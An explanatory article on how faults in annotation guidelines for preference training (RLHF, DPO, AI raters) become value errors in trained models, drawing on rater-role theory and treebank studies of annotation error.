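# Auditing annotation guidelines as a source of value errors in preference training

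## From written instructions to a trained model

Preference training is a stage in making a language model. After its first training, a model can continue almost any text, but it has no special tendency to answer questions well. The developer therefore collects judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the better ones. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method is useful because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer and, as Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one.

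Raters are the people who make these judgements, or the AI models that now often replace them. They usually work from an annotation guideline, a set of written instructions, definitions and examples for labelling. A clause is one separable rule in a guideline that states a condition and what the rater should prefer when the condition holds. The people who write the clauses have much influence over the finished model. A bad clause can cause a value error, a lasting preference in the trained model that departs from the standard its developer wanted the labels to express.

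The usual notation for RLHF has no symbol for the instructions given to raters. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is a human with certain desires, x is the material to judge and ε is random noise. But they do call the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice", on top of the choice of raters, and they knew of no public research into its effects at the time.

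### One preference pair, from clause to policy

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reproduces some of the instructions that Anthropic gave to the crowdworkers who compared its models' responses. In one worked example, a user who has a cat and has just got a dog asks how to introduce them. One sample response offers a link to a website for advice, and another recommends introducing the animals slowly and giving each its own safe space. The note beside the first response tells raters to view any link with great suspicion, because the assistant has no internet access and very often fabricates websites. This clause has a condition (the response contains a link) and a direction (mark it down).

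A rater who has read the clause should choose the slow introduction from such a pair. Raters indicated the strength of their preference on a scale, but Anthropic discarded comparisons at the weakest level and treated all the others as binary and of equal weight. Each remaining comparison became a preference pair, made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. The pair doesn't record which clause the rater applied, if any.

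Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with non-functional links, although Anthropic had warned about such links and had told them outright that lying isn't helpful. The warning about links was on a separate page of expanded instructions. Some raters may never have opened that page, and others may have read it but liked seeing a link anyway; the labels would be the same in both cases.

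Next the developer fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces the score. An early example comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 prompts for this step. To save time, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking was then split into pairs. Nine responses yield 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them, so a rater who misapplies a clause to one response can get as many as eight labels wrong.

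The last step trains the policy, the language model that people will use. The policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. For InstructGPT, this step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Whatever the reward model has learned about links now affects how the policy is trained to answer questions that no rater saw.

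### The Bradley-Terry model

The link between labels and scores is a formula much older than language models. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the slow introduction scores 1.5 and the link 0.5. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the slow introduction 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives an even split. The prediction depends only on the gap, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. A reward of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another response's reward.

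Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the training loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, a label for the slow introduction gives a loss of 0.31. A label for the link gives a loss of 1.31 and changes the scores much more, moving them closer together. Over many pairs of the same kind, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of labels. If seven raters in ten choose the link, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in the link's favour. The gap would be the same even if the other three raters were the ones who had read the guideline properly.

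Bai and colleagues tested how well the formula describes real raters by checking score gaps against held-out choices. For their reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the formula's probabilities very closely matched how often raters chose the higher-scoring response. For a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, raters chose the higher-scoring response slightly more often than predicted. This is good evidence that score gaps track how often raters prefer one response to another, at least on responses similar to the training data, but it doesn't show that the raters chose well. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, observe that the formula comes from matching players in games, and that how well it fits language-model responses has remained unclear, especially since raters compare each response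 with so few others.

Some developers do without the separate reward model, but they use the same labels, made under the same guideline. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that any reward function has a best policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and uses this to derive the reward from the policy. That reward is β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to response y on prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference in reward between two responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels and the developer can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected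 one less likely, with most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks against the label. A wrong label that came from a bad clause therefore has the most effect where the policy would otherwise have ranked the pair correctly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and more stable training.

### Kinds of guideline

The standard example of a short guideline is the one used for Anthropic's 2022 dataset. The crowdworkers' basic task was to pick the more helpful and honest response or, when they were trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues did not want to define these terms and gave crowdworkers wide discretion, mostly letting them interpret the terms "as they see fit". They hoped that data reflecting a variety of intuitions would be as valuable as a smaller, more closely checked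 dataset.

Besides providing the expanded page of instructions, Anthropic discussed hard cases over Slack with around 30 favoured workers. Partway through the project, it sent them further advice, including a suggestion to view factual inaccuracy as harmful when the question is important. The other workers, who mostly tried to provoke harmful responses, were not in this group. Contributors to the same dataset may therefore have understood "harmful" somewhat differently.

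Long instruction documents are meant to narrow raters' discretion. Lambert writes that when a developer buys preference data from a vendor, the two sides agree on intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. He gives the one OpenAI released for InstructGPT as a popular example. It defines "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", lists examples under each, and explains when one should outweigh another, but leaves the hardest trade-offs to the rater's best judgement. OpenAI amended it during the project and ordered the priorities differently for the training labels than for the final evaluations.

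The published agreement rates don't show whether OpenAI's longer instructions improved agreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%. The first figure compares raters with each other and the second compares researchers with raters, on different material. OpenAI had also picked its raters partly for agreement with its researchers, as Casper and colleagues note, while Anthropic did no such filtering.

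More recent guidelines are often read by an AI model. A model specification (a developer's account of how its model should behave) or a constitution (a list of written principles) counts as a guideline whenever raters use it to label responses. *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic project, kept human labels for helpfulness and had a model judge harmlessness. In Lambert's account of the method, the model receives a prompt, two responses and a principle drawn at random from the list, and picks the response that is better and fits the principle more closely. Two principles in the style he gives are "Is the answer encouraging violence?" and "Is the answer truthful?" An evasive reply might win under the first and lose under the second, so the random choice of principle can decide the label.

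A rubric is narrower still. It is a checklist, often for a single prompt, that an AI judge scores item by item. Lambert reprints one for judging answers to a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its "hard rules" include giving exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer "principles" include using engaging language and leaving out irrelevant detail. Developers can use the resulting score directly as the reward, with no fitted reward model between the written clause and the policy.

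A model may also write the clauses. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics, rewarding it when its weighted items rank the report that humans preferred above the one they rejected. Because the model learns from human judgements, a fault in the guideline behind those judgements could reappear as a rubric item.

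### AI raters as readers of guidelines

Lambert states that the balance of human and AI preference labels in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Cost favors AI raters, since he puts a human label at a dollar or more in 2026 and an AI label at under a cent. AI feedback has become a default method in published work, and the better mixed systems send most pairs to AI raters and reserve the hard ones for people. Yet the big laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. AI raters probably produce most of the labels in open research and a large but unmeasured share of those elsewhere.

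These raters often work from the same text as people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a mixture of human and AI labels, gave its AI raters the guideline its human annotators used. The developers cut only the sentences about using language models and, for models that could not browse, those about web search, then added up to eight labelled examples at the end. Any unclear or wrong clause in the remaining text therefore went into the model's prompt word for word.

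Human and AI raters differ in how consistently they apply written instructions. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automated preference data, human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, while AI annotators agreed with one another on more than 90%. Some of the AI annotators' consistency may come from habits the models share rather than the instructions, so it doesn't show that their labels are accurate. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as high-noise and low-bias, and AI labels as low-noise and high-bias.

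Replacing human raters with AI raters can strengthen the training signal from a faulty clause. If an ambiguous clause splits human raters six to four, the best-fitting reward gap is about 0.4 by the arithmetic above, which is a weak preference. If an AI rater resolves the same ambiguity one way in 95 cases out of 100, the gap is about 2.9, which gives the policy a strong signal. Most of the disagreement that might have alerted someone to the clause also disappears. Anthropic's favoured workers could raise a puzzling case on Slack, whereas an AI rater in an automated pipeline normally just returns a label.

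### Four guideline faults

A guideline fault is a problem in the text or in how its owners manage it, not a slip by one rater. Ambiguity is wording that careful raters can reasonably read in more than one way. An omission is a missing clause for a case that raters encounter, so they have to use their own discretion. A mistaken rule is clear enough to follow, but it leads raters to favour the response they should reject under the developer's own standard. An unmanaged revision is a change to the text after which nobody can tell which guideline version, meaning the exact wording, was in force when a rater made each label.

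## Whose judgement the labels are meant to carry

An auditor needs something to compare a rule or label with before calling it wrong, and for some tasks that is easy to find. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) says that raters mostly agree on "Is 'learn' a verb?", while "Is this comment toxic?" often has no single right answer. She reserves the word "error" for differences caused by things like slips of attention, and argues that datasets should preserve the other, plausible differences. Researchers traditionally call labels reliable if they follow a given standard, and Plank asks which standard that is.

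### What makes a preference an error

A standard here means anything that settles which of two responses is better, or what share of some group prefers each one. It can leave some pairs open. A trained model has a value error, relative to a standard, if it favours responses that rank lower by that standard across a recognisable class of prompts, or favours the right ones by a margin that the standard doesn't support. The pattern must also persist when someone rewords the prompts or samples new responses.

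A single bad answer is therefore not a value error, and neither is a single wrong label or a false answer from a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. However, a few thousand wrong labels of the same sort may well cause a value error. If the standard doesn't determine which of two responses is better, the model can favour either without error.

The definition doesn't settle whose standard to use, and developers haven't always had a single answer. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to their raters' preferences and to their own, because they wrote the labelling instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so customers' values also had some influence. The researchers said they were not claiming that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. But when a rater and a researcher disagree about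 a pair, somebody has to decide whether the label is wrong.

### Three roles for raters

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the decision depends on why the designers wanted labels from other people. He distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters answer as the designers would if they had time to look at every pair. A good instruction refers raters to the designers' position, as in "Which best fits company policy?" The designers may overrule any label they disagree with, because the label is only a prediction of their opinion. Disagreement between raters is a defect, since one of them must have predicted wrongly. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category, partly because OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff when it chose raters.

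In the evidence role, raters know something that the designers don't. If it is a matter of fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the designers should choose raters with relevant expertise and ask, "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" Two pharmacists who disagree about a dose can't both be right, so the designers should check the question again. If it is what a community believes or prefers, such as whether it finds an expression offensive, the raters should represent the community or know it well, and a suitable question is "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" Disagreement is then part of the finding, so the designers should keep the percentages and not just the most common answer. In both cases, the designers need a reason to overrule a label, such as stronger evidence, and Coyne considers it irrational to ignore what the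 raters have supplied.

Raters with authority make the decision themselves. Their labels give the designers reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". They need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the designers have to consent to the arrangement. The instruction should make clear that raters are making a decision, as in "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" Designers defeat the purpose if they overrule a label because they dislike it, although a label still has to reflect a reasonable view of, say, harmfulness. Disagreement is normal, and majority rule is the default way to settle it.

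Coyne argues that a company can give authority over itself to people it hires, instructs and pays, just as governments set up independent agencies to supervise them. Few developers have gone that far. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, argued that developers should not be the only ones to decide how models behave, and trained a model on principles gathered from the public. In the survey behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked responses to contested prompts, and their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set others aside. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI received evidence but did not hand over authority, because it could still set proposals aside.

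Designers can't freely combine these roles. If they select raters who agree with them, they destroy the independence that authority depends on. Anthropic's 2022 project has a milder version of this problem. Coyne reads it as an attempt to gather independent evidence, which the discussions of hard cases on Slack then diluted with the designers' own views. Extension and evidence are compatible if designers want raters to track something outside themselves, such as a community's sense of offence, but then designers should choose raters who are good at tracking it.

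Many guidelines don't make clear whose judgement raters should apply. In one of its instructions for InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to ensure that outputs "are helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take this as a request to apply OpenAI's policy, the community's standards or their own convictions, and if raters guess differently, the dataset will mix all three. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests it may partly explain the low agreement between raters in much published work. That is plausible, but he has no measurements to support it and calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters.

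### A blunt answer to a grieving owner

Suppose a user's dog has died of an illness that a vet could have treated earlier, and the user asks whether they could have done anything differently. One response is that earlier treatment would probably have saved the dog. The other is that the signs are much clearer in hindsight, and that the user's grief reflects how much they cared. Neither response is false. Ten raters label the pair for helpfulness, and six choose the second, gentler response.

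Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) discusses almost exactly this case. Anthropic suggests that its model Claude shouldn't necessarily tell the owner that nothing could have been done, but could make the points about hindsight and grief, which would avoid deception while framing the truth compassionately. If the ten raters were applying Anthropic's judgement, the four who chose the blunt response would have mislabelled the pair and Anthropic could correct them, whereas a developer who prized directness could correct the other six.

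The ten labels provide almost no evidence about facts. A vet would know whether treatment could have saved the dog, and a bereavement counsellor might know whether blunt answers make grief worse, but the raters answered neither question. If the labels are meant to measure what people prefer, the six-to-four split is the result, and the minority is as correct as the majority. A sample of ten has a large margin of error, however. If the ten were a representative panel with authority to decide, the gentle response would win, even if the designers thought bluntness was kinder in the long run.

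The same trained model can therefore be right or wrong depending on the role. If a reward model's scores predict that 95% of raters would choose the gentle response on this and similar prompts, that is not a value error under Anthropic's passage. As an estimate of public preference, it is a large value error, because the share in the labels is only 60%. If the raters are a panel that decides by majority, the prediction is acceptable, provided that the designers didn't remove members before the count.

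*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that dropping the raters whose answers were least consistent flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers had good reasons to distrust those answers, but a panel with authority might reasonably object to losing members that way.

Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that different raters may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. The six and the four might agree about how to treat a grieving person and differ only over that word. If so, a clearer question would resolve the disagreement, whereas a real difference in values might justify giving different users different models. Consistency checks can't distinguish the two cases, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass them all.

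Coyne advises splitting such a task up. People with the relevant knowledge would judge accuracy, while tone is a matter of style, which he thinks designers may usually decide as they like. He admits that this leaves open how to weigh the results against each other, which is what makes the dog example difficult.

### One reading or many

Designers also have to decide whether raters should apply a single belief or report their own. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive annotation and the second descriptive annotation. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive ones. Disagreement in a prescriptive project means somebody misapplied the guideline or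 the guideline was inadequate. In a descriptive project, it may come from carelessness or from a real difference of belief, and you can't tell which from the agreement rate.

To compare the two, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group, who gave their personal views, agreed 73.9% of the time. The group given a detailed guideline agreed 93.7% of the time, and a control group given only a short definition of hate speech agreed 72.5% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, an agreement coefficient that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively.

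The control group is the most instructive for preference training, where guidelines have often defined "helpful" or "harmless" in a line or two. Its members were given a definition and still disagreed about as much as people given none, on broadly the same posts. This was one guideline on one topic, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The 93.7% agreement shows that people could apply the guideline in the same way, but it doesn't prove that the guideline was right about hate speech.

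These paradigms only partly match Coyne's roles. Extension needs prescriptive labels, and evidence about a community's preferences needs descriptive ones. Authority can use either, since a representative group might label responses itself or write the guideline clauses for other raters to apply.

Problems arise when designers collect labels in one way and use them in another. Anthropic's 2022 project gave annotators wide discretion, which made the labels descriptive, but Anthropic then fitted reward models to the pooled labels. That makes sense if the target is the average opinion, but a single score can't show where annotators disagreed.

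For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected criteria, many written by members of the public, for good responses to 986 contested prompts. They released two versions. The full version keeps contradictory criteria. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The core version has at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. When the researchers used either version to score two new responses, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, so pruning the criteria caused little loss of predictive accuracy overall. However, Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

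### Asking about features and asking about rules

Even designers who know exactly whose judgement they want can fail to get it by asking the wrong question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that if a building's rules forbid large dogs, asking people whether a dog is large gives different results from asking whether it breaks the rules.

The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each prohibited three features. The pet code, for instance, prohibited dogs that were large, badly groomed or looked aggressive. The researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments for each code and recruited 3,373 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some participants saw no rule and only marked which features were present. The researchers counted a violation whenever one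 of these participants marked at least one feature. Other participants read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Each item received 20 labels of each kind.

The feature questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two sets of labels differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals where people marking features had disagreed most.

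Another group marked features after learning the purpose of the exercise, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. Its labels still differed significantly from the direct verdicts, so missing context doesn't explain the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

They then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and compared the predictions with people's direct verdicts on new items. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and reported more violations where people had seen none. The average loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20 to 40% random noise to the training labels.

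This would have happened even if every participant had been careful. The people who marked features answered the question they were asked, and the researchers' if-then step turned their answers into verdicts they had never given. More training wouldn't have helped, and adding participants would only have produced a more precise measurement of the wrong thing. So the fault lies in the guideline, though it is a fault only if the designers want people's verdicts. A landlord who wanted strict enforcement might prefer the feature labels and regard giving the benefit of the doubt as the error.

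Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for their feature labels in a different sense from Röttger and colleagues. They class both of Röttger's paradigms as descriptive because even the raters with a detailed guideline judged whether a post met a definition, not whether it broke a platform's rules.

The same problem could easily arise in a rubric for language models. Coyne mentions a DeepMind project that asked raters whether responses violated rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". If DeepMind had asked whether the responses contained financial advice, it would probably have recorded more violations. The size of the increase is hard to guess, because Balagopalan and colleagues studied single items instead of preference pairs, and chose items in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present.

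### Auditing against a declared purpose

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that what auditors find are errors. Every guideline favours some values over others. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that whoever writes a prescriptive guideline must choose which belief to encode, and may disregard minority beliefs in doing so. Descriptive annotation still requires a choice, since someone has to decide whose beliefs to collect. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to align a system to everyone's preferences at once. An auditor who reports a value error may therefore only be saying that they would have written a different guideline.

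This is a fair criticism of auditors who apply their own standard, but an auditor can apply the authors' standard instead. Suppose a clause told raters to prefer responses assuring the dog's owner that nothing could have been done. Anthropic writes in its constitution that Claude should not tell even white lies, so the clause would conflict with that aim. An auditor who saw no harm in white lies would still have to report the conflict.

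An audit of this kind needs a declared purpose, and some developers now publish one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the October 2026 revision, which arranges the guidance around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Röttger and colleagues count such openness as an advantage of prescriptive annotation, because people can challenge a belief once it is in writing.

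However, a declared purpose is often too loose to determine which response in a particular pair should be preferred. When OpenAI had a model rank responses by the Model Spec, it conceded that an objective reading of the Spec wasn't feasible. Where two honest readings of a purpose lead to different labels, an auditor can report an ambiguity but not an error. A guideline that serves a bad purpose well would also pass this kind of audit. People who object to the purpose itself have to raise that with the developer as a moral or political matter.

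An auditor can still check whether the developer has been honest about the raters' role. Coyne warns of misattribution, in which a company presents decisions as the work of experts or the public while keeping most of the control, so that it seems less responsible for any harm. An auditor can detect this without deciding which values are best, by comparing the company's public account with its instructions to raters, its reasons for hiring and dismissing them, and a record of the labels it overruled.

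## Telling a fault in the guideline from a rater's mistake

Even when an auditor knows which standard the labels should meet, the rater behind a wrong label may have either misapplied a sound guideline or correctly applied a faulty one. A single label almost never shows which happened. A developer can retrain or replace a careless rater, but if a clause in the guideline is at fault, the next rater who follows it will make the same error.

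Linguists faced this problem long before anyone trained a chatbot. They build treebanks, collections of sentences whose grammatical structure annotators have marked by following a written guideline. In the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of English text, every word has a part-of-speech tag, such as noun or adverb, and many phrases have a function tag, such as subject or location. Researchers train programs on one part of a treebank and test them on another. When a program's answer differs from the treebank's, they can check the sentence to see which is right, and quite often the program is.

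### Errors a guideline can and can't settle

Blaheta's *Handling noisy training and testing data* (2002) sorts the Penn Treebank's errors by what it would take to correct them. Type A errors are those a program can find and fix because the annotator's intention is obvious. Under the guideline, annotators should mark "the dealers" in "started by the dealers" as the logical subject, since the dealers do the starting. Several annotators marked the whole phrase "by the dealers" instead, which a short script can correct by moving the mark.

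A person has to confirm Type B errors, though anyone with the guideline can see the right answer. For example, an annotator tagged "hit" in "hard hit by" as a past tense, when it is a past participle with the same spelling. Some Type B errors follow a pattern, so a program can at least list possible cases. Others are isolated, like the verb "long" tagged as an adjective, which Blaheta attributes to a typo or a moment of inattention.

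Type C errors occur where the guideline doesn't supply an answer. For example, "ago" follows its noun phrase, as in "three years ago", whereas English prepositions come before theirs, and the treebank had no tag for a word that behaves like this. Annotators always tagged "ago" as an adverb, except in six of the treebank's sections, where they sometimes tagged it as a preposition. Blaheta could offer no obvious correction, because somebody would first have to decide the rule.

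The "ago" errors are useful to an auditor because they depend on who did the work, whereas a typo can turn up anywhere. When a guideline doesn't cover a case, each annotator tends to settle into a habit, so the labels vary from one annotator's share of the text to the next. Blaheta found something similar with the manner tag, which some annotators gave to almost any adverb ending in "-ly", including "suddenly" and "significantly", and others did not.

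A guideline can be partly to blame for Type A and B errors as well as Type C. Blaheta expects unclear or counterintuitive guidelines to keep producing Type A errors. The rule about "by" was clear, but annotators had to remember it as an exception, because most other function tags go on the whole phrase. If many raters break the same clear clause, the clause probably needs attention too.

Preference data has very few Type A errors, because a preference label normally doesn't record what the rater was thinking, and a program would need that information to correct the label. A possible exception is when a rater has the rating scale backwards and disagrees with everyone else so consistently that reversing all their labels would be safe.

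Blaheta's scheme also has no category for a clear rule that is wrong. This hardly matters in a treebank. Rahman and Sampson (1999), in *Extending Grammar Annotation Standards to Spontaneous Speech*, don't claim that the rules of SUSANNE, another grammatical scheme, are "correct", and they say the opposite choice would sometimes have worked equally well. They want annotators to treat similar cases alike. A preference guideline has to do more than that, because a clause that rewarded flattery would do harm however consistently raters applied it.

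### How often the guideline is to blame

Blaheta trained a program on 20 sections of the treebank to assign function tags, ran it on another section, and examined its apparent errors. In 44% of cases the program alone was at fault, and in 20% it had been given a wrong analysis of the sentence. The treebank was definitely wrong in 18%. Another 13% were Type C errors, in which the program's answer matched many training examples and the official answer matched many others. He called the last 6% dubious because the guideline didn't clearly favour either answer, but the cases were too rare to count as systematic.

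Annotators had broken a clear rule in about 18% of the cases where program and treebank disagreed, and the guideline had given no clear answer in about 19%. These figures leave out the cases where the two agreed, and Blaheta points out that researchers usually miss an error in the treebank if their program makes the same one. Auditing preference labels with a reward model has the same problem, because a model that has fully learned a bad clause will agree with the labels made under it.

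The guideline looks worse in part-of-speech tagging. Manning (2011), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, classified a sample of the apparent errors made by a tagger that got about 97% of words right. In 28% of them, the treebank was inconsistent or had no standard to apply. Another 12% involved words whose correct tag was unclear even in context, and in 15.5% the treebank was wrong. The tagger was at fault in the remaining 44.5%.

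Manning concluded that better descriptions of the grammatical categories offered more room for progress than better machine learning. He also thought the gains would be limited, since some words may not fit any small set of categories, and a rule for them would be a convention with little linguistic basis. His largest group of errors, "inconsistent or no standard", covers both gaps in the guideline and rules that annotators applied unevenly, so it doesn't fully separate the guideline's faults from the annotators' mistakes.

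### Two experts and a 500-page guideline

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that sorted disagreements between people, with no program involved. In *Definitional, personal, and mechanical constraints on part of speech annotation performance*, Babarczy, Carroll and Sampson (2006) studied what limits human accuracy when the guideline is about as precise as anyone can make it. They used the SUSANNE scheme, which has 333 tags for words. According to Rahman and Sampson, its guideline is 500 pages long, with more than four pages on the boundaries of the category "prepositional phrase".

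Sampson, who had created the scheme, and Babarczy independently tagged about 6,000 words of letters, reports and other informal writing. They did the tagging themselves because hardly anyone else knew the scheme well enough to show how high agreement could get. Their tags matched 97.4% of the time, and they traced each of the 183 disagreements to a cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
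| Software quirks, misprints and similar accidents | 21 |
| Slip or misjudgement by an annotator | 53 |
| Participles used as nouns or adjectives | 29 |
| Idioms or senses missing from the reference lists | 6 |
| Facts that an annotator didn't have | 59 |
| Vague or contradictory guideline | 15 |

Some of the annotators' slips were careless, and others came from missing obscure clauses. In "1992–93", for instance, the scheme requires "1992" to be tagged as a year and "93" as an ordinary number, a rule that Babarczy and colleagues admit is easy to overlook and arguably not very logical. Ten of the 15 guideline faults came from two passages that gave contradictory instructions for acronyms such as "A.G.M." One annotator tagged it as a code name and the other as a common noun, and both could defend their choice.

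Babarczy and colleagues concluded that failures to apply the scheme were a much more serious limit than faults in the scheme. The scheme was responsible for 15 (about 9%) of the 162 disagreements that remained after excluding the 21 accidents.

That percentage depends heavily on what counts as the guideline. The 29 disagreements over participles arose because the scheme required annotators to follow a dictionary, but their electronic dictionary had no definitions, so they couldn't use it to decide whether "training" was a noun or a verb form in a particular sentence. An auditor would probably call that a fault in the materials. Adding those cases and the six missing idioms and senses brings the total to 50, or 31%.

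The 59 cases of missing facts are harder to classify. Under the scheme, annotators had to tag a proper name according to its original bearer. To tag "Medau" in "the Medau Society" correctly, they had to know that the society's exercise system was named after a man. The rule does determine an answer, but few raters will have the knowledge to apply it. If rules like this count as faults, the materials account for 109 of the 162 disagreements, or 67%, and annotators' slips account for the other 33%.

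Both ways of counting are reasonable because they answer different questions. Babarczy and colleagues asked whether the scheme determined a right answer, and it nearly always did. A developer paying for labels will care more about whether better materials would have prevented the disagreement. The researchers thought a fuller dictionary would have resolved many of the disagreements.

Another reason to treat 9% as a low estimate is that two people who know a scheme this well may share unwritten habits. Where the text gives no instruction, they could both fill the gap in the same way, and the experiment would record an agreement.

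Babarczy and colleagues ran two more experiments with different software, and one result bears on the growing use of AI models to suggest labels for people to check. When one annotator corrected the output of an automatic tagger and the other chose from a menu of possible tags, agreement fell from 98.0% to 96.3% on one text and 95.4% on another. The annotators were good at catching the tagger's random errors. The drop came from places where the tagger followed slightly different conventions, such as allowing "disturbing" to be an adjective. Excluding those cases raised agreement to 98.1% and 97.3%. If this holds for preference labels, human checkers will catch an AI rater's random errors more reliably than cases where it interprets a guideline clause differently.

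Sampson and Babarczy (2008) extended the comparison from single words to the structure of whole sentences in *Definitional and human constraints on structural annotation of English*. They again found that the difficulty of following a well-defined scheme limited agreement more than the difficulty of defining one. The result is surprising because they doubt that grammar has firm boundaries. Chang (2014), in a review of their book *Grammar Without Grammaticality*, reports their view that a language has patterns of behaviour but no binding rules.

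Classifying the functions of the parts of a clause caused much more trouble than any other area they examined. Blaheta also studied function tags, which may help explain why the guideline came out worse in his figures. Function depends more on meaning than word class does, and value judgements depend on meaning even more.

### Does the result carry over to values?

Some errors are surely the rater's mistake. Rewording Anthropic's warning about links would not have helped a crowdworker who never opened the page it was on. Even SUSANNE's experts sometimes failed to look things up. In one experiment, an annotator working without the electronic dictionary seems to have relied on their own sense of whether a verb was transitive, although the scheme required them to check.

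However, Babarczy and colleagues could find that annotators were a bigger problem than the scheme only because the scheme was so strong. Preference guidelines often define their main terms far more loosely. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the group with a detailed guideline disagreed less than a quarter as often as the group with a short definition, so most of the second group's disagreement can't have come from carelessness.

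When Rahman and Sampson extended the SUSANNE scheme from written English to conversation, they ran into problems of principle that more careful annotators couldn't have solved. In one recording, children are playing horses and one shouts "Gung!" It could be an exclamation or an imitation of a noise, and analysts can't tell which from the recording. In another, a woman disapproves of someone who would sleep with "a first date to a Dutch s- sailor". She may have been correcting herself or adding a detail about the date. Rahman and Sampson didn't want a scheme that forced analysts to guess, but they couldn't find a neutral way to mark such cases.

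Annotating meaning is difficult even when the task is well defined. In *Designing and Evaluating a Semantic Annotation Scheme for Compound Nouns*, Ó Séaghdha had two annotators classify the relation between the nouns in compounds. They reached reasonably good agreement, and their disagreements showed where the guideline could be clearer. But the disagreements also had a very long tail of different kinds, and he judged that a fully exhaustive guideline wasn't feasible.

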